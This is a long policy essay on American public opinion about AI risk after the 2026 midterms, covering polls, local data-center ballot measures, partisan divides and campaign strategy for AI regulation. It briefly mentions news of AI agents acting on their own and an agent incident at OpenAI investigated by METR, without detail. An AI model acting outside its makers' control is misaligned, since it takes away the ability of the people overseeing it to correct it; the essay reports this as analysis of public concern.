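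Many Americans who fear for human survival may be thinking of people misusing AI rather than of machines acting on their own. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. The poll followed two months of news about agents acting on their own. Someone who mainly fears misuse might want strict limits on who can use powerful AI, which would do little to prevent a system from escaping its makers' control.

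Support for caution was broad, whichever danger people had in mind. When Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of AI development, 30% of respondents said companies should stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% said they should slow down. AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September and found that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, 8% too slowly, and about a quarter at the right pace (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Few people trusted the industry to restrain itself. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 86% wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed them down.

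Both pollsters finished their interviews just before 29 September. On that day, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The accord followed weeks of alarming news and preceded an election, so public concern may have contributed to it. But the timing is also consistent with officials reacting to the July disclosures without pressure from voters, and with companies preferring voluntary commitments to a law.

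### Where AI ranked among voters' priorities

In October, pollsters asked people which issues mattered to their votes. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) compiles several of the results, including those from an AP-NORC survey of 1,119 adults and a Gallup survey of registered voters. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, health care and the war in Iran ranked highest in Gallup's survey.

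Other figures come from Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026), an opinion article, and Lundry's *Data Center Doldrums* (2026), a polling newsletter. The two largest surveys of people who had voted were the exit polls and the AP Voter Poll, which covered about 80,000 voters in all fifty states, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026).

| Poll | Question | Result for AI or data centers | Results for other issues |
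|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, 8 to 12 October | Is it among the issues most important to your vote? | 35% (AI) | Economy 85%, cost of living 84%, health care 69%, Iran war 64% |
| Gallup, 1 to 19 October | Is it extremely important to your vote for Congress? | 30% (building data centers) | Iran 47% |
| NBC News, October | What is the most important issue facing the country? | 3% (AI data centers) | Cost of living first |
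| TrueDot, 29 October | What is the most important issue in your vote? | 3% (data centers), 14th of 15 | Not comparable |
| NBC News exit poll, 3 November | Was it a crucial or major factor in your vote for Congress? | 56% (AI and data centers) | Government corruption 90%, cost of living 89%, Iran war 74% |
| AP Voter Poll, November | Was it crucial? | About 25% (AI data centers) | Corruption and cost of living well ahead |

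NBC News alone reported figures of 3% and 56% within weeks of each other, mostly because it asked different questions. AI ranked well behind the cost of living whichever question pollsters asked. Most people who worried about human survival still voted with the cost of living in mind.

The polls do not clearly show how much the salience of AI had risen since the spring. In the Navigator Research and Echelon Insights polls in May and June, only 1% had put AI first. Reason points out that 3% is a small minority but much higher than in 2024, when, in its view, nobody would have named data centers. This may well be right, but the questions were different and the change is no larger than the margin of error in an ordinary poll. AP-NORC's 35% also cannot be compared with the 3% in its December 2025 survey, because people in that survey had to name the issues themselves.

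In April, only 6% of the senior congressional staff surveyed for Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) thought AI or data centers would be among the three issues most important to voters. AI did rank outside the top three in the October polls, as most of the staff had expected, but a lower-ranked issue can still lose a party votes.

### Forty-seven votes on data centers

On election day, voters in ten states decided 47 local measures about data centers, according to Lundry, who tracked them. The side that wanted restrictions won 46. About 260,000 people voted on the measures, and 73% of them supported restrictions. Other trackers counted fewer measures but also found that the restrictive side won nearly all of them. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) cites a count of 40 wins out of 41, and Reason reported the day after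 the election that the restrictive side had lost two of 41.

In February the city council of Wilmington, Ohio, rezoned about 546 acres of countryside for a data center. Residents collected enough signatures to put the decision on the ballot. The developer's deal reportedly collapsed over the summer, but about 80% of voters still chose to overturn the rezoning. They probably wanted to prevent another attempt, or to rebuke the council.

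Lundry sorted the measures by what voters had to decide. The table leaves out one measure, from Perry, Ohio, which set financial conditions on very large data centers and passed with 87% of the vote.

| What voters decided | Number of measures | Average share for restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Whether they wanted data centers locally (advisory) | 10 | 81% |
| Whether to allow a specific project | 6 | 79% |
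| Whether to ban data centers of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Whether to pause approvals | 7 | 74% |
| Whether to ban data centers above a certain size or power use | 14 | 71% |
| Whether to adopt a procedure that did not mention data centers | 5 | 51% |

The restrictive side's only defeat was over a procedural rule in Harwood, North Dakota. The rule would have required large industrial projects to go through an outside review and a public hearing before approval, but about three-quarters of the 430 voters rejected it. Yet 86% of Americans told Quinnipiac that they wanted independent safety standards for AI companies. People may support a review in an interview but see it as red tape on a ballot. Harwood is very small, though, and its rule would have applied to other industries too.

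We cannot infer from the results how the whole country would vote, because in many of these places residents had already organised against data centers, which is often how the question got on the ballot. National surveys suggest that opposition was still widespread. In both the NBC News and CBS News exit polls, 76% of voters opposed a data center in their own community.

### Whether data centers decided the election

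Democrats won control of Congress, and some of their most surprising victories were in states with many data centers. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that the Democrats who ended long Republican control of the governorships in Texas, Ohio and Georgia all took a hard line on data centers. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa defeated Governor Greg Abbott after promising to halt new data center approvals. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown ran advertisements calling his Republican opponent, Senator Jon Husted, "the face of data centers in Ohio", and won by about five points. According to CBS News (2026), Ohio voters who opposed a local data center favoured Brown.

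Several researchers and campaigners concluded that the issue had helped Democrats. In a Talking Points Memo article, University of Massachusetts survey researchers suggest that Republicans suffered from their links with an unpopular industry. Climate Power, a campaign group, commissioned an exit poll that gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centers among voters in contested areas, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026).

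But voters can prefer one party on an issue without basing their vote on it. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most opponents of data centers backed Democrats, and concluded that the opposition had benefited the party. Its exit poll found that 87% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans were opposed. In an electorate with equal numbers of each, all voting for their own party, Democrats would win 58% of the opponents' votes even if data centers had not changed anyone's mind. In fact, most Republicans who opposed data centers still voted Republican.

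TrueDot, a polling firm, tested how much voters exaggerate an issue's influence when asked about it directly. It asked a random half of 1,952 registered voters how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57% answered "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether these positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked how much only if they said yes. In that half, 33% reported any influence. OpenAI paid for the survey and had an interest in a low figure, but random assignment makes the 24-point difference hard to dismiss. The difference suggests that the 56% in NBC's exit poll is also too high.

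The candidates' results also count against a large effect. Democrats who led their advertising with data centers tended to do worse than other Democrats, and strategists in both parties told the New York Post before the election that the message was performing poorly. Reason's explanation is that a Democrat gained little by attacking data centers because nearly all candidates had turned against them. Candidates in difficult races may also have been quicker to try a new issue.

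Democrats had plenty of other advantages. In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 32% approved of Trump, which Ipsos called a low point across his two presidencies. Voters were unhappy about prices and the war. Lundry thinks that data centers were a real issue but that the election was about affordability, and this seems the most reasonable reading. Data centers may still have changed the outcome of a close race. Researchers could test this by comparing the swing to Democrats in counties with data center proposals to the swing in similar counties without any.

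### Why voters acted on data centers before loss of control

Much of the anger about data centers was about money. In TrueDot's survey, 23% of voters named higher electricity bills as their main worry about data centers, ahead of harms from AI and strain on the power grid at 15% each and water use at 13%. In a University of Houston poll, 76% of Texas voters expected a new local data center to raise their bill. Lundry points out that people can vote against a large building they think will raise their electricity bills, while they can't vote against the price of groceries. Concern about the cost of living, which had kept AI low on voters' lists, therefore added to the opposition to data centers.

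People were also more likely to oppose a data center the closer it was to them. When Stockton University polled New Jersey voters, 40% favoured and 40% opposed data centers in the country as a whole, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% opposed one in their own town. The risk of losing control of AI cannot be tied to a particular town, so warnings about it cannot benefit from proximity in the same way.

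Another reason comes from the extended parallel process model. A resident of Wilmington could easily vote (self-efficacy), and if her side won, the land would no longer be zoned for a data center (response efficacy). There was no ballot measure on whether companies should build superintelligence. A voter who feared losing control of AI could choose a candidate for Congress, but that candidate would also hold views on prices, Iran and immigration, and could not stop a company from training a more powerful model without the votes of many other members.

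Data centers also gave people a way to express anger about having no say. In TrueDot's survey, 28% said that "politicians aren't listening" had affected their vote, more than the 23% who cited the data centers themselves. This feeling could help a campaign about loss of control, since most citizens have even less say in decisions about advanced AI than in a rezoning. But people angry about data centers could direct that anger at a particular council and vote on a set date.

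The 15% who mainly worried about harms from AI suggest that some people who vote against a data center are afraid of AI itself. In August the University of Massachusetts researchers asked 1,000 adults about data centers, and opponents gave their reasons in their own words. The environment came up in 28% of answers and quality of life in 15%. One respondent feared for the region's water, and another mentioned noise, energy and the look of the buildings. Quieter data centers that used less water and power would resolve these complaints, but the AI inside them could be just as dangerous. If a town refuses a data center, the developer may also just go to the next town.

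### The gap between the parties

Democrats were more concerned than Republicans in every autumn poll that compared the parties' worry about AI or their views on its pace of development. In YouGov's September poll, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. AP-NORC found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly. In June, the AI Policy Institute found a gap of only five points between the parties on whether Congress should address loss of control.

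The divide looks like it is growing fast, but its size depends on the question. AP-NORC's September poll found a 22-point gap on pace, yet similar shares of each party wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control. The parties also agreed about protecting workers and promoting innovation. They disagreed more about environmental harm and competition with other countries, issues on which party loyalties were already strong.

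The election campaign did not clearly widen the partisan gap on data centers either. In August the University of Massachusetts survey found that 76% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans opposed a data center in their community, a gap of 24 points. The CBS exit poll in November found a gap of 25 points. The comparison is rough because the first survey covered adults and the second covered voters. Still, it gives no sign that Republicans had begun to defend data centers because Democrats were attacking them.

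The parties may yet divide over AI. They drew apart on climate change as voters learned where each party stood, and the midterm election made their positions on AI easier to tell apart. Reason describes Trump as perhaps the only national politician to speak well of data centers, while the University of Massachusetts researchers argue that Democrats now have an electoral reason to make AI regulation part of their agenda. If they do, Republicans who worry about AI will increasingly hear that worry from Democrats.

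For now, neither party has won the public's trust on AI. In AP-NORC's September poll, 23% trusted Democrats more and 21% trusted Republicans more, but 39% said neither could be trusted to do a good job. In Pew Research Center's July survey, 51% agreed with neither party, but the two questions differ, so the lower figure in September does not mean that people had started to choose sides. Campaigners still have an opportunity to seek support from both parties, though probably a smaller one than before the election.

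### After the election

AI was still getting some attention in late November, but there is little evidence on whether that attention had begun to fade. Newspapers were still discussing data centers at the end of the month, mostly to explain the election. From 20 to 23 November, The Economist/YouGov (2026) asked 1,623 Americans whether AI was advancing too quickly and whether the government should regulate it more. This shows that editors still considered AI worth asking about, but it is weak evidence of how often other people thought about it.

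New events may also have kept people thinking about AI. In mid-November a string of outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase and other large organisations, and a network fault grounded flights across the country. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up* (2026) that these disruptions drew attention to AI, although the government and the companies had no evidence of a cyberattack. The Economist and YouGov asked about the outages too. If the disruptions kept people thinking about AI, their attention in November would be weak evidence of how long the effect of the September warnings lasted.

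The same poll asks people to choose the most important issue, and YouGov has tracked the answers for years. Comparing the share who chose AI in each poll from July to December would be the simplest way to see whether it rose in September and fell after the vote, if AI was an option throughout. Researchers could also count Google searches, as Trippenbach and colleagues did, and keep searches about data centers separate from searches about extinction. Otherwise, searches prompted by a local fight over a power line would be mistaken for fear of losing control of AI. A clear fall by December would not be unusual, since the extra thought that viewers gave to nuclear war after *The Day After* faded within weeks.

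The American surge is hard to compare with opinion abroad because few published polls from other countries cover the same months. In Britain, Ipsos did not include AI among the eleven issues it listed in July, so its later monthly indexes could show whether the September warnings had any effect there. In China, 凤凰网 reported the employees' letter within a day, but as news about American companies and their government, and did not cover how Chinese readers reacted. People in both countries could read the same warnings as Americans that autumn, but they were not voting in the American election, in which candidates spent months telling voters that data centers would raise their bills. Comparing either country with the United States could therefore help separate the effect of the warnings from that of the campaign.

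## Whether governing AI requires mass attention, and what that attention costs

Many campaigners want the alarm of autumn 2026 to last because they think governments won't restrain AI companies without it. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes report that Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with PauseAI at its Brussels conference that February but asked for more public support. They argue that a politician can believe an expert's briefing and still do nothing, because acting means fighting an industry her government is courting, and her constituents never write to her about it. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* states that most people already want AI to slow down, but da Rui and Fournes think there is still no body of voters that politicians can count and that will remember the issue at the next election.

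The campaigners' argument has three premises:

1. Governments act against an organised industry only when voters care about the issue.
2. Campaigns can make voters care.
3. The resulting pressure will produce rules that reduce the risk the campaigners fear.

Trippenbach and colleagues need all three because they expect everyday worries to create "policy demand" for rules on AI in general. ControlAI's Miotti and colleagues, who campaign only about extinction, think a vague dislike of AI can even do harm.

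### Whether governments act only when voters care

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper made a well-known case for something close to this claim in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011). He studied the rules on hostile takeovers, in which one company buys another against the wishes of its managers. Many people can lose their jobs in a takeover, but the public rarely pays attention to the rules, so parties and legislatures mostly stay away and leave organised managers to write them. Culpepper called this quiet politics. He thought managers won through skilled lobbying and legislators' deference, not through campaign donations. Morgan and Ibsen, in *Quiet Politics and the power of business*, quote his conclusion that "business power goes down as political salience goes up".

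AI companies are well placed to influence policy when the public isn't paying attention, because few legislators can judge how to test an advanced model, and many of the people who can are employed by the companies.

Business lobbying seems to do worse when the public is watching. American Affairs describes a study by Mark A. Smith of more than 2,000 issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce, one of the biggest spenders on lobbying, took a position. The Chamber tended to lose unless public opinion was on its side. Research on policy more generally finds that governments respond to public opinion, and more so on issues people think are important. But Toshkov, Mäder and Rasmussen (2018) examined 306 issues in Denmark, Germany and Britain and found that public support made a policy change only slightly more likely.

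Public attention also seems to affect what legislators discuss. *Who Leads?* (Barberá, Casas et al., 2019) cites research in which changes in the issues Americans named as the country's most important problem closely matched changes in the share of congressional hearings on those issues. This match may not show that the public influenced Congress, since a recession, for example, can alarm both at the same time. A hearing is also much easier to get than a law.

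Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, argues that a statistical error produced Martin Gilens's 2005 finding that American policy hardly reflected the wishes of people on low and middle incomes. Many political scientists accepted that finding for two decades. Gilens had analysed only policies on which income groups disagreed, and a pattern that holds across all policies can disappear in such a selection. According to Strength In Numbers, the selection left out 80% to 90% of about 2,000 policies. Enns finds that Congress responds to the public as a whole at least as strongly as to interest groups.

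Enns and Culpepper may both be right, because pollsters seldom ask about obscure rules. Barabas (2016) found that studies get different results when they start from polls than when they start from the issues before Congress. If pollsters ask mostly about subjects in the news, research based on their polls will miss many of the quiet decisions that companies win.

A single AI law can involve both kinds of politics. Voters may notice whether Congress requires safety tests, but few will follow the argument over who conducts them or what counts as failing. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes industry pressure that delays AI rules before anyone writes them, weakens them in draft and undoes them after they pass. Public attention would have to last through all three stages to prevent this.

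Governments sometimes regulate a technology without waiting for voters to demand it. In 1974 leading molecular biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain gene-splicing experiments. Two years later, when most people had probably never heard of the technique, the US National Institutes of Health made safety rules a condition of its grants.

In late 1991, as the Soviet Union was collapsing, American voters did not want to send money abroad, and a first proposal to help secure Soviet nuclear weapons failed. Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar brought in arms-control experts to brief their colleagues, and within weeks the Senate approved a version of it by 86 votes to 8. The resulting programme deactivated more than 7,000 nuclear warheads, although the mass movement against nuclear weapons had faded years before.

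In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have made developers of the largest AI models liable for catastrophic harm. Much of the industry had opposed it. A year later he signed a milder law that requires these developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Hardly any voters named AI as a priority at the time. The episode fits Culpepper's account fairly well, since experts and a few committed legislators got a law, but not the one companies had fought hardest.

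Governments can therefore make some useful rules without mass attention. But none of these cases required a government to stop a rich industry from building its main product. The biologists had asked for restraint themselves, and no company lobbied to keep the warheads. The campaigners' claim is stronger for a ban on superintelligence than for testing or incident reporting.

Groups without much money can also use quiet politics. *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper, 2021) cites research on Danish trade unions that do well in private negotiations. ControlAI is attempting something similar with its briefings. Miotti and colleagues report that in Canada a single employee with no policy experience briefed 89 lawmakers in about half a year, and that Parliament held several hearings on AI's risks. But hearings place little burden on companies, so the briefings have not yet met the resistance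 that a ban would provoke.

### Whether campaigns can make voters care

In a post that Marginal Revolution reproduced, Andy Hall cited Americans' long and fruitless dislike of social media. That example is discouraging for anyone who hopes public attention will lead to AI regulation. In July 2024 the Senate voted 91 to 3 for a bill to protect children online, but the House let it lapse without a vote. A decade of bad news about social media companies had not made Americans care enough to force the House to act.

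Other governments did act. *In the Metaverse, Politicians Can Hear You Scream* (Culpepper, Lee and Shandler, 2026) points to two European Union laws on large technology companies and a strict privacy law in California, all passed since journalists revealed in 2018 that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users. Culpepper and colleagues think a corporate scandal can turn vague dislike into a demand for rules.

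Researchers surveyed people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States in March 2023 and invited them back ten days later. Of the 3,986 who completed both surveys, some read an article about the Cambridge Analytica scandal and others a neutral article about a well-known retailer. Those who read about the scandal rated the regulation of technology companies 0.44 points more important to them personally, on a five-point scale. Strong support for regulation rose from 36% to 50% among centrists and conservatives who read about the scandal, and from 53% to 63% among progressives who did.

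Readers of the scandal article also said they were more likely to protest, sign a petition or contact a politician, although the increase was not significant in France and Britain. The article made people much angrier, and Culpepper and colleagues attribute nearly all its effects to anger. The article differs from most warnings about extinction, which frighten people without naming a wrongdoer.

The comparison probably exaggerates the gain in salience. The retailer article did not mention technology policy, so any article about Facebook might have made the subject seem more important. Participants also rated its importance just after reading, without weighing it against prices or health care, which people usually rank above AI.

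News coverage can also get people talking outside a survey. For *How the news media activate public expression and influence national agendas*, King, Schneer and White (2017) persuaded 48 mostly small American news outlets to publish articles on chosen policy subjects at times the researchers picked at random. Over the following week, the extra Twitter posts about the subject added up to about 63% of a normal day's total, which is roughly a tenth more than usual for a week.

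Both experiments support the claim that publicity can make people care for a while. Neither tracked participants for months, and the studies of films about nuclear war and climate change found that people's extra attention or activity faded. Campaigners also can't control when a scandal happens, though they can help reporters explain it.

### The costs of keeping people alarmed

A campaign that tries to hold the public's attention for years has to keep warning about something that has not happened. Many Americans are already tired of hearing about AI. False alarms may lead them to reject a warning about it, though fatigue alone does not. In 2009, the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that American tornadoes killed or injured more people in areas where false alarms had been common, presumably because fewer people took shelter.

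Weather forecasters can show that some of their warnings were right, but if a warning of extinction proved right, nobody would be left to benefit. If people prevent the disaster, the warning looks false, a problem known as the preparedness paradox. Including a date makes this worse. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". If people are still alive in 2030, many will remember the date and forget that he wrote "could".

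Critics already use old warnings in this way. Serazio's *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) begins by describing a panic about AI that sounds like the one that autumn, then reveals that it took place in 2023. Readers may well conclude that alarm about AI comes round every few years and passes. But the example does not show that a prediction failed, because the 2023 pause letter did not predict a catastrophe by 2026.

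Frightening people is also harmful in itself. When Caroline Hickman and colleagues surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries in 2021, more than 45% said their feelings about climate change harmed their daily lives. The survey could not separate the effect of campaigns from that of fires and floods. Still, anyone who tries to alarm a whole country should expect to cause some people distress, including many who will never write to a politician. That distress is easier to justify if the campaign gives them something useful to do.

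Mass attention may also lead parties to take opposite sides. In the Cambridge Analytica experiment, people on the left and right reacted to the scandal similarly. Culpepper and colleagues think this is usual when parties have no clear positions on an issue, except in scandals that involve politically active chief executives. Several of the best-known people in AI now deal publicly with presidents and parties, and by autumn 2026 Democrats were already more worried about AI than Republicans. A loud campaign before each election would give candidates more reason to take opposing positions.

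### Whether the pressure falls on the right risk

Public anger can focus on a different problem from the one a campaigner meant to expose. Upton Sinclair wrote his 1906 novel *The Jungle* to expose how Chicago's meatpacking companies treated their workers, but readers were more disturbed by what went into their sausages. Culpepper said in the Democracy Paradox interview *Pepper Culpepper Says Good Populism Can Save Democracy* (2026) that Americans halved their meat consumption within months. Congress passed laws on meat inspection and food purity in 1906 but did little for the workers.

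AI campaigners could have the same experience, as the votes against data centers suggest. For someone who fears extinction, a popular law addressing some other danger could be worse than no law if it convinced legislators that they had dealt with AI.

Companies can also redirect public attention once they have it. Culpepper's 2021 article cites a high-profile Swiss referendum in which voters rejected an inheritance tax after business associations persuaded them that it would kill small and medium-sized firms. AI companies could likewise present safety tests as a burden on start-ups or an advantage for China.

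Da Rui and Fournes take seriously the objection that a mass movement might become violent or drift towards general hostility to AI. They answer that PauseAI keeps to one demand, a pause, and won't ally with groups it expects to encourage violence. It does work with people who have other worries. In February 2026, PauseAI UK and Pull the Plug, a group concerned with AI's existing harms, organised a march of about 300 people in London, and each supplied about half the marchers. Organisers would find it much harder to hold millions of angry voters to a shared demand than to explain one to 300 people.

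### The charge that extinction warnings sell AI

Some critics think that warnings of extinction help the companies they seem to accuse. Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic need investors to believe that they are building the most powerful technology in history, since both are considering selling shares to the public. On this view, a warning that AI could end civilisation can work as an advertisement even if the person who gives it is sincere, because it implies that AI is powerful enough to do routine office work.

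Coxon had anticipated the charge and wrote that the warning was "not a marketing stunt". Serazio replies that a danger can be real and still help to sell the product. That is true, so the charge is not evidence either way about whether AI is dangerous. A drug company might profit from publicity about a disease, but doctors would still have to find out how many people had it.

The charge also fits less well with how companies sell AI. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and empowering entrepreneurs. If warnings of extinction helped sell subscriptions, we would expect advertisers to mention extinction more often. Miotti and colleagues complain that companies instead soften their warnings. They report that Anthropic's head of growth described adjusting the company's communications to seem "less over the top". When a US senator asked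 Sam Altman whether an earlier warning about humanity's existence had been about jobs, Altman did not correct him and went on to discuss employment.

Investors may react differently from customers, and some evidence supports Serazio. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, people who read about extinction rated AI as more capable of causing harm. To test whether this helps sales, researchers could give managers who buy software a warning about extinction, an ordinary advertisement or neither, and ask how much they would pay for the product.

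A company's warning can be judged partly by the regulation it then asks for. In the Democracy Paradox interview, Culpepper said he thought Dario Amodei wanted regulation "on his terms". A company that warns of catastrophe and then supports only rules it already follows gets publicity while changing little about what it does. Supporting a law that could delay its next model would be much better evidence of sincerity.

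### Having proposals ready

If the public can't stay alarmed for long, campaigners need to make the most of the short periods when it is. In 1984 the political scientist John Kingdon described such periods as policy windows. In his account, people notice problems, specialists develop proposals, and the political mood changes, mostly independently. Governments can pass major reforms when all three come together, often after a disaster. The window soon closes, so specialists who start drafting after the disaster are usually too late.

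In 2007, a year before the financial crash, the American law professor Elizabeth Warren proposed an agency to protect borrowers, and Congress created one in 2010. The crash alone had not been enough to secure strong rules, according to a Prospect review of Culpepper and Lee's book *Billionaire Backlash*. Culpepper and Lee argue that scandals temporarily make it too embarrassing for legislators to protect an industry. Culpepper told Democracy Paradox that almost every reform they studied depended on someone who had pushed a solution for years and then seized such a moment.

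This evidence is weaker than it sounds because it comes from cases where reform happened. For every proposal that was ready when an opportunity came, there may be dozens that never got one. But preparing a proposal takes few resources, and it also helps with misdirected anger. Voters who are furious about a chatbot or a hacked hospital rarely demand particular clauses, so whoever has a draft can influence what the law covers. Industry lobbyists know this too and will have their own drafts.

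### Official reports and disclosure

A law can also force a government to return to a subject after voters have stopped thinking about it. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* compares ControlAI with other campaigns, including Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, which called for what became Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008. The act set binding limits on emissions and created an independent committee that reports on progress every year. Ministers must reply to its reports.

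In July 2022, when Britons were worrying far more about prices than the climate, the High Court ruled that the government's plan for cutting emissions lacked the detail the Climate Change Act required. Friends of the Earth and the other groups that had sued needed lawyers and a statute to win, but not mass public attention. Such laws and agencies still need political defenders. In 2025 the Conservative Party promised to repeal the act, and the Trump administration tried to shut down most of the work of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the agency Warren had proposed.

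A similar committee on AI could report each year on what the most capable systems can do and which safety promises companies have kept. Reporters would then have a reason to cover AI even in a year without a scandal.

Disclosure rules put more direct pressure on companies. After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal killed thousands of people in 1984, Congress required American factories to publish how much of certain toxic chemicals they released each year. Executives disliked seeing their factories at the top of newspapers' lists. Reported releases fell by about 45% between 1988 and 1999, though some of the drop may have come from companies changing how they calculated the figures, and other environmental rules also became stricter.

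Disclosure matters especially for AI because an incident can alarm the public only if someone reveals it. The political scientist Thomas Birkland defined focusing events partly as events that policymakers and the public learn about at the same time, such as an earthquake. AI companies, however, can know about an incident before the public does. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) reports that OpenAI seems to have known about one incident involving its agents many months before the public did. The research group METR investigated the Hugging Face incident without taking payment from OpenAI, which makes its account easier to trust than a company's own.

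California's law requires companies to report serious incidents to the state, which is due to publish yearly summaries from 2027. The summaries will not name the companies, so they will put less pressure on any one of them than the lists of toxic releases did. People could also get used to frequent reports of minor incidents, and nobody yet knows whether this effect will outweigh the pressure on companies.

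### Local groups and issue publics

Da Rui and Fournes argue that a movement must exist before a crisis to make use of it. PauseAI had spent less than $600,000 in three years and built groups in more than 15 countries, but in 2026 it had only enough money to last until October. Volunteers who already know one another can fill a meeting within days of an incident, while a campaign that relies on advertisements has to find its audience again each time.

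The best evidence that local organising has lasting effects comes from the Tea Party, a conservative American movement. It held rallies across the country on 15 April 2009, and rain kept people away from some of them. The economists Andreas Madestam, Daniel Shoag, Stan Veuger and David Yanagizawa-Drott found that places where it stayed dry later had more active local groups, more Republican votes in 2010 and representatives who voted more conservatively. Since the rain was unrelated to local politics, the larger rallies probably caused the difference. However, hundreds of thousands of people took part that day, compared with 300 in London.

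An issue public is the minority who care strongly about one issue and act on it even when others ignore it. Such a minority can defeat a much larger group that cares less. In April 2013, polls found that about 90% of Americans supported background checks on more gun buyers, but a bill to require them won only 54 of the 60 votes it needed in the Senate. It failed partly because of the Senate's rules and the weight they give to rural states, and partly because of gun owners who would vote on that issue alone, which few of the bill's supporters would do.

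Barberá and colleagues analysed Twitter messages from 2013 and 2014 and found that members of Congress followed the public's choice of subjects more than they led it, and that they responded more to their own supporters than to the general public. A few hundred committed voters in a member's own party may therefore influence that member more than a slight rise in concern across the whole district.

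An issue public for AI may already exist, although few of its members have joined anything. About 2% of voters in The Argument's poll both expected extinction and ranked AI highly, which would amount to roughly three million people. Even if rounding has doubled that figure, the true number would far exceed the combined membership of all AI safety groups. Finding these people and giving them something to do might cost less than persuading everyone else, and would distress fewer people.

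Miotti and colleagues would object that a few million organised voters are too few, because they expect governments to ignore a demand for a ban from one small faction. They are probably right about a treaty that demanding. But that many voters could still defend an incident-reporting law when companies try to weaken it while nobody else is paying attention.
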